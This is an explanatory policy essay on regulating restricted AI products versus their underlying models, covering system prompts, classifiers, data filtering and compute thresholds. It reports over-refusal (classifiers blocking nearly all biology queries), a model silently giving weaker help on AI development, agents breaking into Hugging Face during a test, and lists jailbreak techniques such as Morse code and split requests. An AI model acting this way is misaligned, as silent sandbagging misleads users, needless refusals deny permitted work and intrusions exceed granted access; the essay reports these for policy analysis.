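# Restricted Products Built on Powerful AI Models: Should Oversight Attach to the Model or the Product?

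## What a restricted product is and how it is made

A restricted product is an AI product whose maker has deliberately made it do less than the underlying model can. Examples include homework tutors, companion characters, customer-service assistants, versions for teenagers such as OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, and general assistants that decline to explain how to culture a dangerous virus. The same general-purpose model can power all of them, so lawmakers concerned about such products have to decide whether to examine the model with its full range of abilities, the restricted product, or the company responsible for either. That decision depends largely on how the product is restricted, because some restrictions are only contract terms, while others limit what the model learns in training.

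### Model, system, product and company

The underlying model is the trained AI model that a product runs on, with all the abilities its training gave it. Physically it is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Developers set those numbers in stages. During pre-training the model processes enormous quantities of text and other data and acquires broad knowledge; during post-training the developer refines its behaviour with examples and feedback. (Engineers call the output of pre-training alone a "base model", which is a narrower idea.)

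A customer cannot do much with a model alone, because it is a file of numbers. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and software that screens content. The product is the system as sold, with a name, a price, an intended audience and some promises about what it will and won't do.

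A restricted product may involve one company or several. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers from the Institute for Law & AI, sorts companies by role, such as developing a model or deploying an application, because one company may have many roles. Google develops models, deploys them in its own Gemini products and rents out the computers they run on. Anthropic was also both developer and deployer when, in June 2026, it launched one underlying model as two products: Claude Fable 5 for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of vetted organisations.

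In the other arrangement, one company trains the model and another builds the product. An invented example is a small firm that sells a homework tutor for 12-year-olds. The firm rents a general-purpose model from a large developer, sends it each child's question over the internet and pays for what it uses. It adds a cheerful character, a list of school subjects and a page for parents. The model can also discuss toxicology, write attack software and play a jealous boyfriend, and the firm wants to keep all of that from children.

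### Restrictions around the model

The cheapest way for the firm to restrict its product is through the terms of use, which might limit the tutor to schoolwork and to children whose parents have signed up. Terms can be very precise. LawAI gives the example of a platform that forbids using its tools to make political advertisements while allowing other political speech. But terms don't change what the model can do, and a user can ignore them. They work only if someone monitors for violations and closes accounts. Bengio and colleagues note that some misuse is hard to detect, and that enforcement sometimes affects researchers doing useful safety work. Monitoring also reduces honest customers' privacy. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, partly to catch attacks spread over many separate requests.

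A developer can also restrict access by checking who the user is, including their age, profession, employer or nationality. The model keeps the restricted ability, and users who pass the check can use it. Access to a single model can also vary by subject. Anthropic planned a programme for selected biology researchers that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards on Fable 5 but keep the cybersecurity ones. These checks can fail because people can borrow an account or lie on a form, and some facts are hard to verify. When a US government order in June 2026 required Anthropic to shut out foreign nationals, the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and it suspended access for everybody. The tutor firm has a similar problem on a smaller scale, since a parent's credit card shows that an adult paid but is little evidence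 of who is typing. Checks also burden honest users, who have to fill in paperwork and disclose information about themselves, and a capable amateur without an institution behind them may not qualify.

Most of what makes the product a tutor, though, is in its system prompt, the standing instructions that the product's builder gives the model before the user says anything. These might run to a page, and they tell the model to be a patient teacher of 12-year-olds, to help with mathematics, science, history and English, to give hints before answers, and to steer politely away from everything else. The persona of a product's model is the character, role and manner it has been instructed or trained to keep.

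Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, describe these instructions as a stack. The model's provider writes the top layer, which nobody below is supposed to override. The application developer writes the next layer, and the user's own preferences rank lowest. So the tutor firm can narrow what its provider permits but has no authority to widen it, and it can rewrite its own layer in an afternoon. Providers train their models to give higher layers priority, so models strongly tend to follow this ranking but are not guaranteed to. Neumann and colleagues' review of 287 papers on such instructions found contradictory claims about what the instructions achieve. Some studies report that stating values explicitly reduces unsafe answers, while others report that models follow values from their own training more reliably than values a builder writes in.

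Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, measured how well a system prompt alone keeps a product on topic. They wrote prompts for 21 narrow assistants, such as a bank helper and a medical scheduler, and listed permitted and forbidden behaviour in each. They used 3,351 factual exam questions as off-topic requests. They also had another model rewrite those questions to look like requests within the assistant's role while keeping the same answers.

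The best commercial models of 2025 handled plain off-topic questions well. GPT-5 refused 98 percent of them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused nearly all. When the questions were disguised, GPT-5 refused 63 percent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 still refused more than 95 percent. Cheaper models and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter, did far worse. Meta's Llama 3.3 refused 70 percent of the plain questions and 4 percent of the disguised ones, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a budget model, refused only 8 percent of the plain ones. These figures are more than a year old and the leading models have improved since, but a small firm that rents the cheapest model it can find may not benefit.

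Stricter behavior also meant refusing legitimate questions. GPT-4o mini refused about a third of the questions it should have answered. When Lei and colleagues added a reminder of the system prompt after each user message, Llama 3.3's refusal rate for disguised questions rose from 4 to 85 percent, but the share of legitimate questions that Google's Gemma 3 accepted fell from 74 to 37 percent.

A system can also slip out of its persona during a long conversation, without the user trying to trick it. In *RoleBreak* (2026), a test of extended spoken role-play, even the strongest system first did so at about the tenth turn, and a homework session can easily last longer than that.

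A safety classifier is a separate AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks or reroutes those it flags, so it does not depend on the main model obeying instructions. When Fable 5 launched, flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry went to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user received a notice. The underlying model still has the ability, as the existence of Mythos 5 shows. The company that runs the classifier can switch it off for chosen customers. The tutor firm, as a tenant, cannot remove its provider's classifiers, but it can add its own in front of them.

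To get past a classifier or any other restriction, users need a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a model to do what its restrictions should prevent. Bengio and colleagues list some that have worked, such as writing a request in Morse code, writing it in Swahili or another language with little training data, and splitting a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces spread over several conversations. Many current models resist most of these, but people keep finding new ones. A jailbreak may unlock only one narrow behaviour. Developers most fear universal jailbreaks, which work across a whole class of forbidden tasks.

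To leave room for error, developers set classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent. Anthropic calls this band the safety margin. Its burden falls almost entirely on honest users, and far more on specialists than on others. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an earlier test of the method, the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of general chemistry questions and 26 percent of expert-level ones. Fable 5 showed a similar disparity on a larger scale. Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards came into play in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but it later wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that almost all biology queries had been blocked at launch, which made the product barely usable for biologists. An update in August cut the rerouting of biology-related queries to a weaker model by about 85 percent. People asking about their blood tests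 could then get answers, but professional biologists remained shut out because questions in virology, toxicology and molecular design were still rerouted.

Rerouting comes with a notice, but a restriction can also be silent. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the AI newsletter *The Batch*, reports that Fable 5 at first gave deliberately weaker help with building advanced AI without telling users. Developers objected loudly, and Anthropic switched to open refusal or rerouting. Silent restrictions matter for oversight because neither customers nor an outside inspector can easily tell them apart from a model's lack of ability.

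### Restrictions inside the model

Further training, unlike the methods described so far, changes the model's weights. A developer can reward the model for refusing certain requests, train it against known jailbreaks, train it to adopt a persona, or use "unlearning" methods that try to suppress particular knowledge. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety research, points out, such training takes data, computing power and access to the training process, none of which a system prompt requires. Our tutor firm could at most pay for light additional training, if its provider offers that service.

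Such training usually teaches a model to hold an ability back but leaves most of the ability in place. Anyone who can retrain the model can often recover the ability quickly. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that existing techniques for making open-weight models resist tampering consistently fail within several hundred steps of retraining, which is a small amount of training. Even harmless retraining can undo a safeguard. In their experiments, one of the stronger suppression methods quickly stopped working after the model was trained on ordinary encyclopedia text. A firm that trained a rented model on its own lesson plans might therefore weaken a safeguard without noticing. Unlearning can also damage neighbouring knowledge and make a model worse at legitimate work.

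The innermost restriction is to leave material out of the original training data, so that the model never acquires the ability. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without a filter for biology that might help someone make a weapon. The filter flagged suspect documents by keyword, and in one version a small classifier then selected which of them to drop. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. They also resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing material, over ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand.

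The filtered models could still use the dangerous information well when given a passage that contained it. An assistant with a search tool can fetch such passages, so filtering works best for knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and word fragments, whereas O'Brien's team removed whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of related biology. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents instead, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The effect grew with model size, but the largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards. *Open Technical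 Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a test in which one version of filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss, a pair of much larger open-weight models from OpenAI. It also treats as unsettled whether larger models, which learn more from fewer examples, need more thorough filtering.

When omission succeeds, no prompt can bring the ability back, and restoring it requires teaching the model the subject. But every product built on the model then lacks the ability, including one for vaccine researchers who have passed every check. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a partial solution: a provider could give trusted users a model connected to a database of the missing material and give everyone else the same model without the database.

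All the outer restrictions depend on the weights staying on the provider's computers. Once a developer releases a model openly, users can run it without an account, system prompt or classifier, and can retrain it. Bengio and colleagues stress that such a release cannot be undone because nobody can recall the copies. Theft would have much the same result, though they knew of no publicly confirmed case up to December 2025.

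### Keeping to a subject and withholding an ability

The word "restricted" covers two different aims. The tutor firm wants its product to stay on schoolwork, while the company that rents the firm its model wants nobody to get help with a bioweapon, whether through the tutor or by any other route.

The tutor does little harm if it occasionally chats about football, so an average over many ordinary conversations is a fair measure of how well it works. *OffTopicEval* provides this kind of evidence. An average is close to useless for weapons knowledge, because one universal jailbreak shared online could outweigh a million correct refusals. The relevant evidence there comes from skilled people who spend weeks trying to break the safeguards. A good result on one kind of test is weak evidence of a good result on the other, since a product that strays off topic every day may never reveal anything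 dangerous, while an expert may still extract dangerous information from one that stays on topic with ordinary users.

The available tools also differ. A developer can leave much of virology out of the training data, but it could hardly leave out flirtation, flattery or talk of despair, which run through ordinary writing and which a model needs in some form to discuss a novel with a teenager. Bengio and colleagues observe that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Makers of companion characters and products for the young often most need to prevent a way of behaving towards a particular person over time, so they have to rely mainly on prompts, classifiers, age checks and further training.

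Different companies are responsible for the tutor's two aims. The small firm wrote the list of school subjects, while the large developer built the barrier around weapons knowledge, which the small firm can neither inspect nor repair. If the tutor seriously harms a child, or a stranger uses it to reach the model's dangerous skills, who should have been under legal oversight, and what should the law have required of them beforehand?

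There are four main answers. The first is to oversee the underlying model, because it keeps its abilities whatever the product looks like. The second is to oversee the product, because that is what the child used, and its maker chose the audience and the character. The third is to oversee the developer as an organisation, including how it tests, secures and makes decisions about all its models, even unreleased ones. The fourth is to divide the duties between the model's developer and the product's maker, as the European Union's AI Act already attempts to do.

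## The case for overseeing the model

People who want the law to examine the model start from the fact that most restrictions on a product like the homework tutor leave the underlying model's dangerous abilities in its weights. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the case at length. Its 24 contributors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They defined "frontier AI" as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale, such as evading human control or guiding a non-expert through making a biological weapon.

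Many AI rules apply only in particular settings, such as policing or critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues thought such rules valuable but expected them to leave some of the worst risks uncovered, partly because nobody can list a new model's abilities in advance. Overall performance improves smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic or answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes improved abruptly. Researchers dispute how real those jumps are. Users also keep finding abilities after release; for instance, they discovered that models solve problems better when told to reason step by step. A regulator who watches only a few sensitive industries may miss a customer elsewhere who finds a dangerous ability, and a developer cannot build a safeguard against an ability it doesn't know about.

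Models also spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. The next month a Stanford team spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA into an imitation of ChatGPT. At the time, training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars and running one cost very little, so many more people could misuse a dangerous model than could build one.

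Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted oversight to begin during development. Developers would register and report their most advanced projects, test each model for dangerous abilities, and let outside experts examine it. The results would determine whether and how the developer released the model, and the developer would repeat the assessment if users found something new. An authority would enforce the standards, possibly by licensing.

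### One model behind many products

If a thousand firms rented the model behind the homework tutor, a regulator who examined only products would test the same weights a thousand times, each time through a different system prompt. Examining the model once covers the part the products share. Repairs to the model also take less work than repairs to each product. One change, such as the training-data filter that O'Brien and colleagues tested, reaches every product without any work by its maker, and one mistake in the model reaches every product too.

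Some harm can happen before there is a product, and a law that applied only to products on sale would not cover it. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that thieves could take a model before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the independent evaluator METR reported that August. No customer was involved. A product-only law would also not cover the strongest models while they stay inside a company, which may be for months. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on charts that Anthropic published in December 2026, describes three unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Such models can already be doing AI research, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes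 that public benchmarks can't show how much they speed it up.

The argument has now moved even further from products. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A company would not pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic by publishing its loss figures. Kaplan wants to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight. That risk arises inside the laboratory, from a model at full strength, whatever the company sells to the public. He also cautions that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. It does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage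 of training that teaches a model to write code or solve science problems. The proposal would also have companies measure their own models.

In their 2023 paper, Anderljung and colleagues conceded two points that weaken the case for looking at the model alone. They wrote that better tools, such as a search engine, let a model do more even if its weights stay the same, and that whether an action is harmful may depend almost entirely on context that developers cannot see. For example, the same paragraph of advertising copy could be used in a company newsletter or as propaganda. The argument for model-level oversight is therefore much more persuasive for abilities like weapons design, which are dangerous in almost any product that exposes them, than for how a chatbot talks to a lonely teenager.

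### Counting the arithmetic of training

A regulator of models has to decide which ones to examine. The research group Epoch AI has more than 3,700 models in its database, and most pose no large-scale danger. Lawmakers have usually sorted them with a compute threshold, a rule that applies once a model's training compute passes a set figure. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The two thresholds that matter most in law are 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

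A simple formula gives a good estimate for the kind of model that powers chatbots:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up the weights, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training data. The 6 comes from the way training works. As the model predicts a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations. (Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and then only the active ones count.)

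A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens comes to

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

One with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens comes to

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

These are the dimensions of two open-weight models from Meta, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B. The smaller model falls short of 10^25 by more than a third, and Meta would have had to train it on about 24 trillion tokens to exceed that threshold. The larger model is at nearly four times the threshold but well under 10^26.

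*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the time, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, about a thousand A100s would take a year to perform 10^25 operations. The paper estimates that renting newer chips would cost roughly $7 million for a training run of 10^25 operations and $70 million for one of 10^26, excluding staff and experiments.

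The formula covers only pretraining. Heim and Koessler recommended that the law also count only pretraining, because later training usually added only about 1 percent and measuring again after every adjustment would burden companies for little gain. The preamble to the EU's AI Act also counts later training and the production of artificial training data. This broader count looks like the better choice now that developers rely so heavily on reinforcement learning.

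Developers often keep both inputs to the formula secret, so Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. When it tested this method on models whose training compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For one Llama 3 model, the estimate was 2.0 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold, while the true figure was 6.3 × 10^24, below it. A regulator with the power to demand the real numbers would not have to rely on such estimates.

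### Why 10^25 and 10^26

The higher figure, 10^26, began as an estimate cited in a footnote by Anderljung and colleagues, who suggested that regulators might start with models that used more compute than perhaps any model to date. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 adopted it in October 2023. Developers who were training models above that threshold, or planning to, had to notify the federal government, report how they protected the weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Both thresholds were to apply only until the Department of Commerce wrote its own definition.

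The order also contained a broader description of the models it was concerned with, which addressed restricted products almost directly. As quoted in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the description included a model even if users received it with technical safeguards against its dangerous abilities, so a developer could not avoid being covered by the description by adding a classifier. But President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025 (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*).

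The EU chose 10^25 because it wanted to include the leading models of the day and their successors. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at about 2.1 × 10^25 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 5 × 10^25. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the line poses "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risk tied to the most capable models, and gives the developer extra duties. The line is less decisive than the American one, because a European developer can argue that a model above it is safe, and the European Commission can designate a model below it. The American placeholder covered every general-purpose model above 10^26 and none below it.

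California lawmakers tried to combine the two approaches. An early version of their bill SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. After industry objected, lawmakers replaced the second test with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. The final bill would therefore have exempted models that matched that performance but cost less to train, which the early version would have covered. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill anyway, and California's later law on AI developers, SB 53, also uses the 10^26 threshold.

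### What a compute threshold misses

Sara Hooker, who then led the research laboratory of the AI company Cohere, was one of the 24 contributors to the 2023 paper, though contributors did not necessarily endorse all of it. A year later, Hooker became the best-known critic of its proposed measure with *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker called existing thresholds "shortsighted" and argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes fast. On this view, lawmakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. No model in use at the time met the American criteria, so the order directed attention to imagined future systems and away from harms people could already study. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a Cohere policy paper, asked for thresholds that change over time and clearer rules on counting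 compute. Cohere develops models, so it has an interest in the outcome.

Developers have several ways to get more ability from less training. In distillation, a large "teacher" model produces the examples used to train a small "student" model. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note by the law firm Fenwick, explains that the student can be nearly as capable while staying under the EU's compute threshold of 10^25, although the EU could still classify it on other grounds. Someone can also retrain a finished model for a new purpose, which usually takes less than 1 percent of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

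The compute a model uses when answering raises a harder problem. Many models now work through a question at length, or try it many times and keep the best answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that this might let a model below a threshold match one above it. The gains have limits, since a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times its normal computing power probably could not use most of it. A law could count answering compute too, but it would then be a rule about products rather than models, because a model's legal status would depend on how people use it. The same weights might fall below the threshold in a tutor that replies in two seconds and above it in a research assistant that spends a day on one question.

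In January 2025, Caputo predicted more broadly that AI rules would apply to the wrong stage of development if progress continued to shift away from pretraining. Nearly every major rule was based on the assumption that bigger pretraining runs were the main source of progress, but companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large runs and were turning to models that reason before answering. Caputo also worried about the EU law's use of the word "model", because systems and agents built around models might become the greater source of risk.

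This was about half right. Pretraining did not stall: Anthropic's unreleased November 2026 model improved sharply on pretraining loss, according to 机器之心. But compute still became a weaker guide to ability. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and some much less. They included models that advanced the state of the art. IT之家's Chinese report on the disclosure, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), says he credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that the figure includes the later stages of training. A reply there notes that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have exceeded 10^26, since McCandlish said only "most".

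Even so, this is stronger evidence against the 10^26 line than Hooker had in 2024, when the objection was largely about what might happen. McCandlish said that the line alone could miss capable models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended a 10^25 line since June 2026. McCandlish expects the lower line to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

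### The reply that a threshold is only a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk. Training compute correlates with loss, loss with ability, and ability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. (Pachocki's proposed limit, based on loss, is one step closer to risk.) They would therefore use a compute threshold only to decide which developers must notify the government and test their models. The test results would determine what safeguards a model needs. They say Hooker misjudged this role and described existing laws inaccurately.

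Compute has practical advantages as a first filter that better measures of risk lack. A developer knows roughly how much compute a model will need before training starts, but nobody can test the model's abilities until it exists. The companies that rent out computing power can help check the figure without seeing the model's design. Cheating is also difficult, because a developer who cuts compute without changing the training method gets a weaker model. The burden falls on organisations that can afford large training runs, which spares the tutor firm. Other laws use rough filters too. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires extra risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

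Several later papers reach similar conclusions. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) opposes using a compute figure to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that compute or cost may be the only workable measure until governments can evaluate models well themselves, and that registering a model places little burden on the developer. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says lawmakers keep choosing compute thresholds mainly because they are easy to use.

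The filter argument works well for harmless models above the line, because their developers can run the tests and then drop unnecessary precautions. It works less well for dangerous models below the line, whose developers don't have to test them unless another rule requires it. Heim and Koessler foresaw that better algorithms would make the threshold less effective, but they expected this to happen gradually. In 2024 they placed the leading models between 10^25 and 10^26 and considered anything higher the next generation. Two years later, some of the Claude models that advanced the field were still below 10^26. A 10^26 line therefore needs a second criterion based on ability, like the one in the EU's law or the early version of SB 1047. The need is less urgent with a 10^25 line, although distillation can produce capable models below that line too.

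### How many models are over the lines

A lower compute threshold covers more models, and their number grows quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts the number of models by projecting global spending on AI computing and dividing it among model sizes in the same proportions as in earlier years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) makes a separate projection from investment, chip prices and the length of training runs.

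| Date | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | about 30 | 2 | Kumar and Manning |
| Start of 2027, projected | not given | about 30 (scenarios from 10 to 80) | Epoch AI |
| End of 2028, projected | 103 to 306 | 45 to 148 | Kumar and Manning |

A list that Epoch AI appears to have compiled in mid-2025 includes 33 models at or above 10^25 and another 22 that might be. The total must be well above 33 by now. For the higher line, the best public figure for December 2026 is the projection of about 30, which may be too high if other companies have also become more efficient. At least one recent model is far over that line. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a *New York Times* estimate of nearly 10^27 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

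Outsiders cannot give an exact count because the leading companies generally keep these figures secret for competitive reasons. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) urges them to publish the training compute of every model, since they already know it and could release it immediately.

To keep the number of covered models manageable, Kumar and Manning consider a threshold that rises with the largest training run so far. A rule covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would apply to about 14 to 16 new models a year. It would have worked badly in 2026 because it would have missed some of the best models in the world. With GPT-6 Astra near 10^27, the threshold would have been just under 10^26, and some Claude models used considerably less compute than that.

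### What the threshold shows about the tutor

A regulator relying on a compute threshold learns nothing when the firm launches its homework tutor. If the tutor runs on the 70-billion-parameter model from the worked example, the model is below both thresholds and nobody has to report anything. If it runs on the 405-billion-parameter model, the EU's presumption applies to the model's developer, as it did before the tutor existed. Writing a system prompt involves no training, and even retraining the smaller model on 10 million tokens of lesson plans would take only 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP by the formula, less than a millionth of what the original training took.

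The firm could then rewrite the prompt to turn the patient teacher into a jealous boyfriend and advertise it to the same 12-year-olds, and the training compute would not change. Heim and Koessler do not dispute this. They want most AI rules not to depend on compute, and for harms that come from how a company applies a model, in education for instance, they want rules based on the type of application.

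## The case for overseeing the product

A firm that sells an AI tutor can turn its patient teacher into a jealous boyfriend by changing only the system prompt and the advertising, which changes the risk to a 12-year-old user. People who favor overseeing products argue that most of the harm from AI depends on choices like these. Some of them talk about regulating "use" and others about regulating products, and the difference affects who is responsible. A swindler who drafts fraudulent emails with a general assistant is misusing it, and a use-based rule punishes the swindler. But a child who confides in a flirtatious tutor is using it as sold, so a rule has to apply to the firm.

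### Harm depends on the setting

*AI safety is not a model property*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), illustrates the argument with phishing emails. The text of such an email is ordinary. It might say that a deadline is close and ask the reader to open an attachment. The malicious part is the attachment or a linked web page, and the model never sees either. A developer could reliably stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing any emails, which would also take the tool away from honest marketing departments.

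In another of their examples, a general-purpose model can't determine whether an essay question is homework. The tutoring firm can safely assume that it is, because the firm sells only help with schoolwork. It already prompts the model to give hints before answers.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model. Email scanners catch phishing no matter who or what wrote it. A company that hosts a model can review an account's whole history, which contains far more evidence of intent than a single request. Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions for content such as AI-generated sexual abuse images of children, which is harmful however it is used. They also think their argument is weaker for accidents than for misuse.

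Narayanan and Kapoor's example of biological weapons is harder to accept now. They argued that the information was already on the internet, that the laboratory work was the difficult part, and that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be sure of never helping a terrorist. Fable 5 supported the last point, since its classifiers blocked almost all biology queries at launch. But Anthropic chose to accept that drawback, and a crude refusal may be worthwhile when the possible harm is a pandemic. Narayanan and Kapoor approve of a similar tradeoff for nude images, where many developers refuse all requests because a model cannot verify whether the person shown consented.

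The dispute is then about how much harm a refusal prevents and how many honest users it turns away, both of which may differ between emails and virology. O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), similarly argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or its setting.

Nathan Lambert's support for regulating applications was also conditional. In *A post-training approach to AI regulation with Model Specs*, written for the newsletter Interconnects during the debate over California's SB 1047, he favored it until someone could show that leading models were meaningfully changing biological or cyber risk. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is evidence that leading models are meaningfully changing cyber risk.

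Engineers in older industries routinely assess safety in context. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, give the example of a self-driving car, which engineers assess for particular road layouts, speed limits and weather. They call this "downstream" safety. "Upstream" work on leading AI models deals with dangers that aren't specific to one application, such as a model that evades human control.

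How much protection the product can provide depends on how much of the model's output can reach the user. Snover's *AI Safety Is a Category Error* describes a system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". This product cannot explain how to make a poison, however capable the model inside it is. The tutor answers in free text, so if the prompt and the classifiers fail, it might output anything its model can put into words.

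A commentary in Fortune (2026) adds the objection that testers certifying a model before release would have to foresee every task, tool and context, including tools that don't exist yet. It argues for continuous evaluation in real use instead, and compares AI with human activities that governments regulate, such as driving and medicine. The comparison also supports early testing, though, because drivers and doctors have to pass examinations before they start.

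### Existing law and the burden on small firms

Perault (2025) makes the political version of the case in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, an essay for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups and so would benefit from lighter rules on building models. The slogan has spread beyond investors. In February 2026, the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* ran an article called *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*.

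Perault draws partly on history. Lawmakers put no duties on the protocols that carry web pages and email, but they held people responsible for how they used them. Similarly, attacking someone with a hammer is a crime, but no special code governs how hammers are made. Perault says that laws against fraud, discrimination and unfair business practices already apply when the offender uses AI. Prosecutors may need technical training to enforce these laws, and agencies may need to coordinate better. He would accept new laws if they address risks shown by evidence and their benefits exceed their costs.

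He also argues that rules on development favour large companies, which can afford dozens of lawyers and engineers to deal with them, while a start-up that wants to train a model already struggles to pay for computing power and talent. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2024), similarly warned that if makers of general-purpose tools are liable for misuse, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will be able to make them.

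This argument is strong for start-ups that train large models but weak for firms like the tutor's, which rent them. A compute threshold places no duties on the tutor firm, while product rules would fall mainly on it and thousands of similar businesses. Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* quotes a similar thesis, that rules based on use often end up with a far broader scope.

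Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, dispute the reliance on existing law. They think the US government has built up a "regulatory debt" by applying laws written for other purposes and industries to new technology. It resembles the "technical debt" that programmers take on when they patch old code to meet a deadline, which makes every later change harder. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to rework those laws and create an expert agency.

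The tutor shows the gap they have in mind. If the firm promised parents a product that keeps to schoolwork and sold them one that flirts, a law against deceptive advertising would apply. If it truthfully advertised a chatbot that acts like a jealous boyfriend, that law would be much harder to apply. Newer statutes on companion chatbots are meant to close that gap.

### How medical-device law uses intended purpose

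Much product-safety law depends on a product's intended purpose, meaning the use its maker states for it. Medical-device law in the United States is a well-developed example, though the maker's statement is not always decisive there.

A medical device is an instrument, machine or similar article "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease", or in treating or preventing disease, among other purposes. Under this definition, a phone camera sold for taking holiday pictures is not a medical device, but it could become one if it were sold for detecting skin cancer.

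The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then has to establish what the maker intends. The federal rule *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), in the eCFR, the online code of US regulations, lets officials infer intent from a product's advertising, its design and the circumstances of its sale. Those circumstances can include the maker's knowledge that people use the product for an unadvertised purpose. For an authorised device, however, officials can't infer a new intended use solely from the maker's knowledge that doctors are using it in a new way. A later seller who gives the product a new purpose has to label it for that purpose.

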